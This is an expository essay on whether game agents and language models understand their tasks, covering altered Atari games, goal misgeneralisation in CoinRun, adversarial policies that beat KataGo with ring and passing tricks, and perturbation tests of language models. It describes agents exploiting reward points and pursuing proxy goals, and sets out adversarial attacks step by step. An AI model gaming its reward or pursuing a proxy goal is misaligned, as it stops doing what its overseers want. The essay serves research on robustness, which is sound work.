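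In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys that attack the player cut an agent's score from 1,838 to 0, but the drop reflects a mismatch between the points and the story in the manual more than the agent's grasp of the game. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey. She also gets points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues found that an agent could earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching than by climbing. Removing the monkeys makes the game safer for a person trying to reach the joey, but it takes away the points that an agent has learned to collect by punching. Even agents trained on the safe version scored zero, apparently because they never got far enough to find any reward.

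The human study has weaknesses as well. Everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice on the original, and people could go on learning while they played it. The agents' weights stayed fixed. Some of the people had little skill to lose, since a beginner who scores −15.2 at Pong is already close to the minimum of −21. The researchers also chose variations on which most agents had done badly, which is reasonable for checking whether those variations are really easy, but makes the average gap between people and agents look larger than it would on a random selection. And people's scores fell on Ms. Pac-Man, where the paper's example of a variation is a new maze. By the study's own definition that change was not a simplification, so the argument from simplifications doesn't apply to it. (The few players in the 2024 study did better in a new maze, which suggests how noisy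 these small samples are.)

None of this changes the finding about the Pong agents, because the researchers identified their shortcut and then tested it directly. In other games, a drop in score shows that the policy depends on something the change disturbed, but not what that something is. The policy might rely on a cue like the opponent's paddle, or the network might react badly to pixels in unfamiliar places. Either would count against a grasp of the game, but only relying on the cue would be a shortcut.

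A defender of deep RL could also say that the test is unfair. In ordinary Pong the opponent's paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height, so a policy that follows either one earns nearly the same reward, and nothing in training tells the agent which one matters. This is true, but it bears on a different question. Someone who has only ever driven to work behind a colleague's car may not know the way. It isn't their fault, and they could easily learn it, but they still don't know the way. The drops are good evidence that particular agents lack a grasp of their games. They are poor evidence that deep RL could not produce one under better training, and the title of the 2025 paper can easily suggest that they are. (A footnote there restricts "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplifications like these.)

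### Knowing how to play but not what for

An agent can also fail a changed game while playing it skilfully. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates a new level each time, so an agent can't memorise a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

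Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. An agent might therefore understand jumping, enemies and gaps well without knowing that the coin matters.

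An agent can collect many coins without aiming for them. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because a character running to the right will often hit a coin on the way. The first agent might have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava more successfully. When it missed the coin, it kept going.

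To find out what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. If the agent had learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the same training had taught the two networks different substitutes for getting the coin, which were moving right for the agent and reaching the wall for the critic.

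By this distinction, the Pong agents seem to have failed in capability. Delfosse and colleagues describe their Pong agents' failure as goal misalignment, but an agent that can no longer catch the ball isn't obviously pursuing another goal skilfully. The Kangaroo agents are closer to the CoinRun agent, except that their reward did favour punching monkeys. Any of these failures could lower the score, but the Pong result undermines the claim that the agent knows how to hit a ball, while the CoinRun result casts little doubt on the agent's skill at running and jumping.

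### Varied training, better inputs and large pretrained models

CoinRun also gives the best evidence that varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much better at going for it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. A small amount of variety seems to help a lot here, because each level with a misplaced coin penalises the rule "run right". But the variety has to be in the relevant feature, the coin's position. The original agents in the 2023 experiment had seen 100,000 different levels and still ran past the coin. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, though, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before agents stopped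 heading for its usual corner.

Atari still lacks the comparable experiment. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 of the games so that researchers can edit the rules directly and train agents much faster. PPO agents trained on the standard versions of 15 games scored lower on most of the modified versions, including some simplified ones. *JAXtari* proposes varying the games during training as a remedy, but its tests use agents trained on the standard versions. It also warns that a drop in score is hard to interpret when a change alters the goal or the best strategy, as removing the monkeys from Kangaroo did. Even varied experience may not be enough, since KataGo, a superhuman Go program, has lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

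Changing what the agent sees has helped more. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the position of each object relative to the player instead of its position on the screen:

$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}}$$

If the whole scene moves by $c$, then $(p_i+c)-(p_{\text{player}}+c)$ is still $p_i-p_{\text{player}}$, so the agent receives the same input and acts as before. Across 13 Atari games, agents given relative positions lost 4% of their score on the HackAtari variations, compared with 30% for the same network given screen positions. The agents given relative positions also played the original games better.

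This is a large improvement, and it suggests that some of the earlier drops happened because agents had to learn the same response separately for each part of the screen. But the designers supplied the insight that only relative position matters, so the agents didn't have to discover it. Relative positions can also leave shortcuts available. In Pong, positions are measured from the player's paddle, so one input is the opponent's height relative to that paddle, which is the quantity the readable agents had relied on.

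Even agents that learn a world model can play well when that model is weak. A world model is an internal representation of a game's states and how they change, which the agent uses to generate practice games for its policy. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, examined five such agents, four of which were excellent at Pong. They froze each world model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game. The agent STORM had averaged 18.7 points, but the new policy trained in its world model got −21, the lowest possible score. DIAMOND's average went from 19.7 to −9.6. When the models generated play under a different policy, balls vanished or changed direction for no reason. Lu and colleagues also ran the same test with new policies for four of the five agents on 26 games, and the new policies did worse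 than the original agents on at least 22 of them.

Each result comes from a single training run per agent, and a policy can fail inside a decent model by exploiting a few errors in it. Still, the gap is large enough that we can't simply infer an accurate world model from a high score. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models may only need to be right about situations close to those the policy currently encounters, because new experience keeps correcting them. When they tested this idea by no longer updating the model partway through training, two agents got worse but one did not.

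Large pretrained models have a different advantage, since they may already know that a kangaroo would want to reach her joey. So far this has not made them better players of the original games. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a benchmark called AtariBench, which tested models that take in images and text, and paused the game while they chose their moves. PPO agents still came first in 14 of the 16 games where it compared the two. That comparison doesn't cover altered games, where general knowledge might help most. Testing models on altered games has its own problem, because a model may have read the original game's code or a walkthrough in training. Even holding out whole games doesn't always keep them out of the training data. SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games, was tested on games whose recorded play it had not learned to imitate,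 but its vision networks had trained on images from some of them.

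## How can a superhuman Go program lose to an opponent that amateurs beat?

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. It normally plays far better than any human, but it lost almost every game to a program that a novice can beat. Go and chess programs seem more likely to have had to learn their game properly than the Atari agents that failed when an opponent froze. Those agents had practised a game that hardly varied, while Go and chess programs get far more varied practice by playing against themselves, and they also calculate ahead before each move.

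In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with the best play. The game ends when both players pass in succession.

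### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi, learned entirely from games against itself. KataGo and the chess program Leela Chess Zero use much the same method. A neural network takes in a position $s$ and puts out two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each possible move and $v$ predicts the result. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations. It explores a move more often if $\mathbf{p}$ gives it a high probability or if it has led to positions with a good $v$. After a set number of steps, called visits, the program plays the move it has explored most.

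The search also supplies the training target. If $N(a)$ is the number of visits that went to move $a$, training pushes the network's probability for that move towards

$$\frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}$$

and pushes $v$ towards the actual result of the game. The network gradually learns to guess at once what the search would have concluded, and a better network then makes the next round of searches better.

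A program with a crude network could play well if it searched enough, so a high rating alone is weak evidence about what the network has learned. In most studies of that question, researchers switch the search off.

### What chess networks know

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether AlphaZero's chess network contains the concepts that people use, although it had never seen a human game. They trained probes to read from the network whether, for example, a pawn was pinned or the opponent was threatening mate. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, but much better once AlphaZero had trained for about 32,000 steps. Those two comparisons help rule out the possibility that the probes computed the concepts themselves.

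The researchers also fitted a simple formula that predicts $v$ from how many more pawns, knights and other pieces one side has. During training, the formula's weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. Judging by the weights, AlphaZero seems to have learned most of what it knows about material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, had compared games between different stages of the program before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of what pieces are worth and that the version at 32,000 had a solid one.

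Probes show correlation, not causation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. To test for causation, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, found directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to strategic themes and shifted the activity slightly along them. The network then solved more of the puzzles that called for the theme being tested, so it seems to use these concepts in choosing moves.

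The same study mainly aimed to find concepts that people don't already have. Its journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how Schut and colleagues tried to teach 13 such concepts to four top grandmasters. Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its calculations and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Studying a few examples shouldn't have helped with new puzzles if AlphaZero's choices in these positions had nothing in common.

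Four players is a very small sample, though, and the study had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues note that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. This worry applies less to a parallel experiment, in which an early version of AlphaZero improved more from examples of a concept than from random positions from AlphaZero's games.

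A network might represent a great deal about the current position but nothing about the moves that follow. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is true of Leela's network when it runs without search. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace the activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position.

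Changing the square where the player's *second* move would land, such as h4, made the network much worse at choosing the first move. In one middle layer, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered one, had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The researchers chose hard puzzles where lookahead was likely, so the result shows that the network can look ahead but not how often it does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies a lot with the position.

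None of these experiments involved KataGo, and results from chess may not carry over to Go. But KataGo was trained in much the same way, so it would be surprising if the method had produced rich knowledge in chess but only superficial tricks in Go.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary began with random weights and played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

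The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took one corner and left some stones inside the area KataGo had surrounded. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead, because the computer rules they played under don't count an area containing enemy stones as territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Human players would usually agree to remove such hopeless stones, so the trick is weak evidence about whether KataGo understands capture, though KataGo had trained under these rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

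They trained a new adversary against this protected version, and it found something more serious. It lures KataGo into building a large group that joins up with itself in a ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary also beat KataGo without the added protection:

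| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Without search, KataGo is about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe. With 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but ten million visits would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, which is far too slow for a practical defence.

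Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs.

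### What the loop shows

Tony Wang, another member of the team and a novice at Go, beat the adversary convincingly. The results therefore form a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary.

The Elo system for rating players has no room for such a loop. It gives each player a single number, and the expected score of a player rated $d$ points above an opponent is

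$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. That lead would make the adversary far stronger than KataGo, and therefore far stronger than any human, yet it loses to beginners. It must be winning by exploiting something particular to KataGo and similar programs, rather than by being better at Go in general.

The team acknowledge on their page *Human games* that the adversary may have played worse than it could have against Wang, the novice, because it was modelling him as if he were KataGo. But they report that other novices also beat it when it was on a public server. The loop doesn't show how large KataGo's weakness is, since one reliable way to beat KataGo is enough to create the loop. David Wu, who developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

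### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings already on the board. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against an updated KataGo from May 2023, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and tried two of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the second, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. The new program uses a vision transformer, whose layers can relate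 distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, according to the team's *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
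| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, as the 4% shows, and they worked well against any attacker that had stopped learning. But each time the researchers trained an attacker against the repaired program, the attacker found another way to win, usually with a ring of a different size or with different stones inside. A human player would see little difference between these variations and would find none much harder to defend against than the others.

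The "gift" is a separate weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves this rule makes illegal.

### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu suggested a mechanism in 2023, in an online discussion entitled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is in danger, the network needs something like a count of its liberties. Because a convolutional network passes information from point to point, a natural way to count is for each stone to tell its neighbour how many liberties lie behind it. In a simple version, where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$, the message from stone $i$ to stone $j$ is

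$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

where the sum covers the other stones connected to $i$. Any stone can then work out the group's total by adding the incoming messages to its own liberties.

In a line of stones, or a group that branches like a tree, information about each liberty reaches a given stone by exactly one route, so the count is correct. In a ring, the information arrives from both directions and can keep circulating, so the same liberty can be counted more than once. A ring with six liberties would seem to have about twelve after the messages had travelled around it once. A program that counted this way would treat the ring as safe while the opponent filled its real liberties one by one.

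To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included, which takes more memory and is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the network would have gained little in training from learning the harder method. KataGo's games against professionals can't reveal which method it uses, because it would have won nearly all of them whether it counted liberties correctly or by this faulty rule. The section before last described the same problem in tests with very few cases on which two rules disagree.

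Wu's best evidence is that KataGo's misjudgement went away when he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The activity was fairly similar up to a late layer, where a few components diverged sharply. Training on ring positions altered the same components.

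This is consistent with Wu's account but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has yet traced the counting procedure in the network. Wu said he was just over 70% confident in the general picture. The vision transformer's losses count against the part of his explanation that depends on convolution. The part about scarce examples could still be right, because the transformer also learned from self-play, where dangerous rings are presumably rare too.

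### Does KataGo know when a group is alive?

KataGo solves other problems about whether groups live or die, including ones with liberties inside the group, and opening the ring reliably cures its error here. Both facts count against the explanation that KataGo never learned what makes a group alive and relies on patterns that usually go with it. If that were true, it should misjudge many kinds of group, and opening the ring shouldn't reliably help. It would also be hard to beat professionals without a good sense of which groups are in danger.

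Tseng and colleagues favour a narrower version, in which the programs fail to represent the ring shape, a feature that amateurs learn easily. The network's activity changes sharply when a single stone completes the ring, so something in the network responds to the difference. It need not be a representation of rings, because a miscounted total would change at the same moment.

KataGo seems to have learned a series of partial corrections instead of the general point that a liberty counts once. After nine rounds of attack and defence, an attacker could still beat it with a slightly different ring. This is evidence against a more generous reading, that KataGo has a sound concept and makes computational slips on rare shapes, like someone who understands multiplication but drops a digit in a long calculation. That reading explains why the errors are so specific, but it also predicts that once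 training has fixed the slip, the fix should carry over to rings of other sizes.

A chess network can find the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network favoured the right move and the final output did not. The lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was working normally in these puzzles, but later layers favoured safer play. When the researchers weakened that bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong, so a wrong move in these puzzles is poor evidence that the network couldn't find the right one.

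KataGo's failures with rings look different from Leela's. In 97% of its failures, Leela predicted a better result for the right move than for the one it chose. KataGo chooses the wrong moves and also predicts an almost certain win while its ring is dying. An earlier layer of KataGo could still hold the right answer, but there is no evidence of that yet.

KataGo may have learned an approximation of the concept of liberties that matches the real concept for almost every group that arises in play. Judged by correct use in new and altered cases, it partially understands capture. It handles an enormous range of positions, many of them beyond any human player, but fails in some that a beginner would judge correctly.

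### Would people do any better?

The team's summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), calls these weaknesses "blind spots". People have blind spots too, and no one would conclude from an occasional blunder that a grandmaster doesn't understand chess.

The comparison is also uneven, because the adversary trained against a fixed version of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. This training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own. No human player has faced an opponent like that. One participant in the discussion with Wu imagined someone querying a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him, and doubted that this would count as beating Carlsen. We don't know what such a search would find, but since nobody can play Go perfectly, every player must have some losing line that a patient enough attacker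 could find.

That objection is weaker because a person could learn the adversary's strategy from game records and use it against programs to which he had no special access. A weakness that simple, shared by several programs, is better evidence of a missing connection than one network's blunder after a long, freakish sequence would be.

If KataGo's blind spot were like a person's, a few examples or a short explanation should mostly remove it. Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo had well over a year of extra training games with rings on the board, but the May 2024 version still lost more than half its games to an attack using a bigger ring. Part of that gap arises because a person can be told how a ring affects the count, while KataGo can only learn by playing more games.

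## What happens to language models when a test is slightly changed?

Researchers can describe a new rule to a language model in words, which they cannot do with KataGo. They can also rewrite a question in minutes, so they have tested language models with many small changes. Most of these perturbation tests follow one of two designs, and a low score means something different in each.

One way to change a test is to keep the concept behind a problem but change the story and numbers. Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls, which leaves 4 × 12 − 30 = 18. In a new version, a florist fills 5 buckets with 14 tulips each and sells 40, which leaves 5 × 14 − 40 = 30. A system that understands the first problem should also solve the second, because the steps are the same, but one that only remembers the first from its training text may not.

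The other design keeps the problem looking the same but changes the rule. In ordinary arithmetic, 36 + 45 = 81. In base nine, a column carries at nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 6 + 5 makes one nine with 2 left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82. A system that repeats the familiar sum will answer 81, so the shortcut would produce a particular wrong answer and not just more mistakes. But people find base nine harder too. As with the altered Atari games, a drop in score is stronger evidence of a shortcut when the new version is no harder than the old one.

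### Words that give the answer away

BERT's failure on the argument test appeared in a test of the second design. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) discusses an item with the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The model must choose between two further statements, that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that they all do. Only the first supports the claim. BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77% on such items, three points below the average for untrained people.

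They then gave BERT only the two statements, without the claim or the reason. This should have made the task impossible, but BERT still reached 71%. One useful cue was "not". It appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of items, and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. With guesses on the remaining items, this rule would score only

$$0.64\times0.61+0.36\times0.5\approx57\%$$

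so BERT must have combined several cues. Niven and Kao found weaker ones in common words such as "is" and "do".

Niven and Kao then added negated items to balance the cues. In these items, the same two statements swap roles, so if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right choice is that all other search engines redirect to it. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average to 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for the versions they trained, but they used only 1,210 training arguments, in which following cue words helped BERT choose correctly.

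McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a similar problem in inference tests, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. But it would also answer yes, wrongly, if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge". In a standard training set for this task, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it.

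They also tested two narrower rules. One is that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other is that a sentence implies any complete phrase or clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". The researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rules give the right answer for half of them.

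Four models, including BERT, were almost perfect on the half of the test where the second sentence followed from the first, and mostly scored below 10% on the half where it didn't. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were consistently applying something like these rules. Online workers found the test hard too, but they got 75% right on the first half and 77% on the second, so their mistakes weren't biased towards the answers the rules give.

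Other tests had suggested that BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on pairs of sentences that differed only in having the two swapped. The inference training apparently did little to make it use that distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the kinds BERT had got wrong to the training data, an increase of about 8%, most of the problem went away. But BERT didn't always improve on kinds they had left out. After training that included many passive sentences where the correct answer was no, its answer was also no for every passive sentence where the correct answer was yes. It seems to have replaced one shortcut with another, much as KataGo learned to defend some rings and not others.

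Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to later models. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews inference tests since BERT and concludes that models rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition, because their scores fall on material unlike their training data. But the inference studies in the review go no further than models such as Llama-2, and in one of them a model's score fell by only about 2% when it was tested on a different branch of computer science. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that today's models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics". They cite work on turning statements into questions, in which earlier networks learned a rule based on word order, but language models given the same data and a different training objective learned one based on sentence structure. Their claim is modest,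 because it allows for some reliance on heuristics, and it fits the more recent evidence better than either extreme.

### New numbers and spare facts in school mathematics

The best-known test of the first design uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions that developers often used to advertise their models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models may have seen the original questions in training, and hypothesise that language models copy reasoning steps from training data instead of reasoning logically.

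They also take the spread of scores as a sign of fragility. The model Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was around 15. But luck alone would produce gaps of this size. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever numbers it contains. The standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is

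$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 18 points. So the spread gives no reason to think that these models were sensitive to the numbers.

The general fall in scores is better evidence, because luck should raise scores as often as it lowers them, but later work has weakened it. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant effect in only 8. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several models. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. A drop that isn't significant could still be real but small. Even so, it is no longer safe to summarize this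 test as showing that models fail when the numbers change. GPT-4o's drop was negligible even in the 2024 study.

Irrelevant facts lowered scores much more. Suppose the baker's problem also mentions that six of the rolls have sesame seeds. The answer is still 18, but a model that subtracts the six will say 12. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added facts like this, scores fell by up to 65%, and giving the models worked examples with similar distractions didn't fix this. Larger numbers can't explain the drop. The models may have been using every number in the question, a shortcut that usually works because school problems rarely include spare ones. Some pupils probably do the same, but subtracting the sesame rolls would show a gap in their understanding too. The 65% figure is for models from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how current models would do.

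Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened questions by adding steps needed for the answer, and scores fell again. Extra steps make a question harder for anyone, as do the longer puzzles in Apple's disputed 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking." Lengthening a problem is therefore a poor test of whether a model relies on shortcuts.

### Order and symbols

Some changes to a test don't even alter the numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave reasoning models lists of logical conditions and asked whether any assignment of true and false could satisfy them all. Shuffling a list doesn't change the answer, but it significantly changed the models' accuracy on every type of problem. On one type, shuffling improved accuracy, apparently because neighbouring conditions had formed chains that led the models to settle on a wrong structure too early.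 This shows that the models' methods depend on order, but people might well find a jumbled list harder to follow too, so it is weaker evidence of a missing concept than subtracting the sesame rolls would be.

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested whether 205 language models could count the identical items in a string. Nearly every model was reliable up to some length and then quickly became inaccurate. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, although a person with a pencil could go on indefinitely. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did, whereas a person who can count to 89 could do so with either separator.

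Each model seems to have a fairly general counting ability whose limit shifts with the symbols, rather than a separate trick for each symbol. When Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models explained about 77% of the variation in the limits, and the symbols only 6%. Models that counted one kind of string well tended to count the others well.

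Reasoning didn't help on average. Among 77 models that could run with or without it, the median change in the limit was zero, although the median model produced 224 times as much text with reasoning on. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help when a model can tie each note to a recognisable place in the input, and a row of identical letters has no such places. Three models they tested could follow much longer chains of steps when each intermediate result had a name.

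### Stories about what someone believes

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories like this one: Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who say Sally will look in the basket show that they can separate her belief from the facts. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) recount Michal Kosinski's early, optimistic claims that language models had acquired some of this skill. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3, which passed the standard stories, failed after alterations that seem trivial to people. Most of these alterations keep the familiar story but change what the character can know.

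Ullman's stories may be in newer models' training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude (with reasoning on and with it off) on two questions per story. In the table, 1 means a model answered both correctly for the right reasons.

| Alteration | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
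| A see-through box holds toys but has a shoe label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The character can't read the road sign | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A trusted friend has told him what is in the box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He filled and labelled the box himself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Someone moves a flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Someone moves a flower from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
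| The person who moves the flower phones him about it | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Reasoning helped Claude with four of the seven alterations and never hurt. When Claude didn't reason, it said that a man who had just put toys in a box and written "nike shoes" on it would believe that the box held shoes. It corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and that reasoning made it use it more reliably. The individual scores are rough because there were so few stories.

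No model fully passed either of the two flower stories in which the returning character could see the flower. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the chest story a "classic false belief task" and gave the usual answer, that the character would look where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. That may be part of the reason, but the models did well on the story about the see-through shoebox. One difference is that the shoebox story says "you can see what is inside", while the flower stories leave the reader to work out that the flower is visible. The models may be good at using a consequence that a story states, but worse at noticing an unstated one that goes against a familiar plot.

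There is a case for excusing them. Both flower stories add that the character doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could push people towards the usual answer as well, and de Haan and colleagues didn't test people on them. But a larger set of results, which they take from an earlier study, shows the same tendency. In one collection of stories, some characters have a false belief and others a true one:

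| Model | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The last three are reasoning models. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones, and o3-mini comes fairly close to that. The reasoning models did better overall, but by much less than the false-belief column alone would suggest.

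### A familiar setting with a different goal

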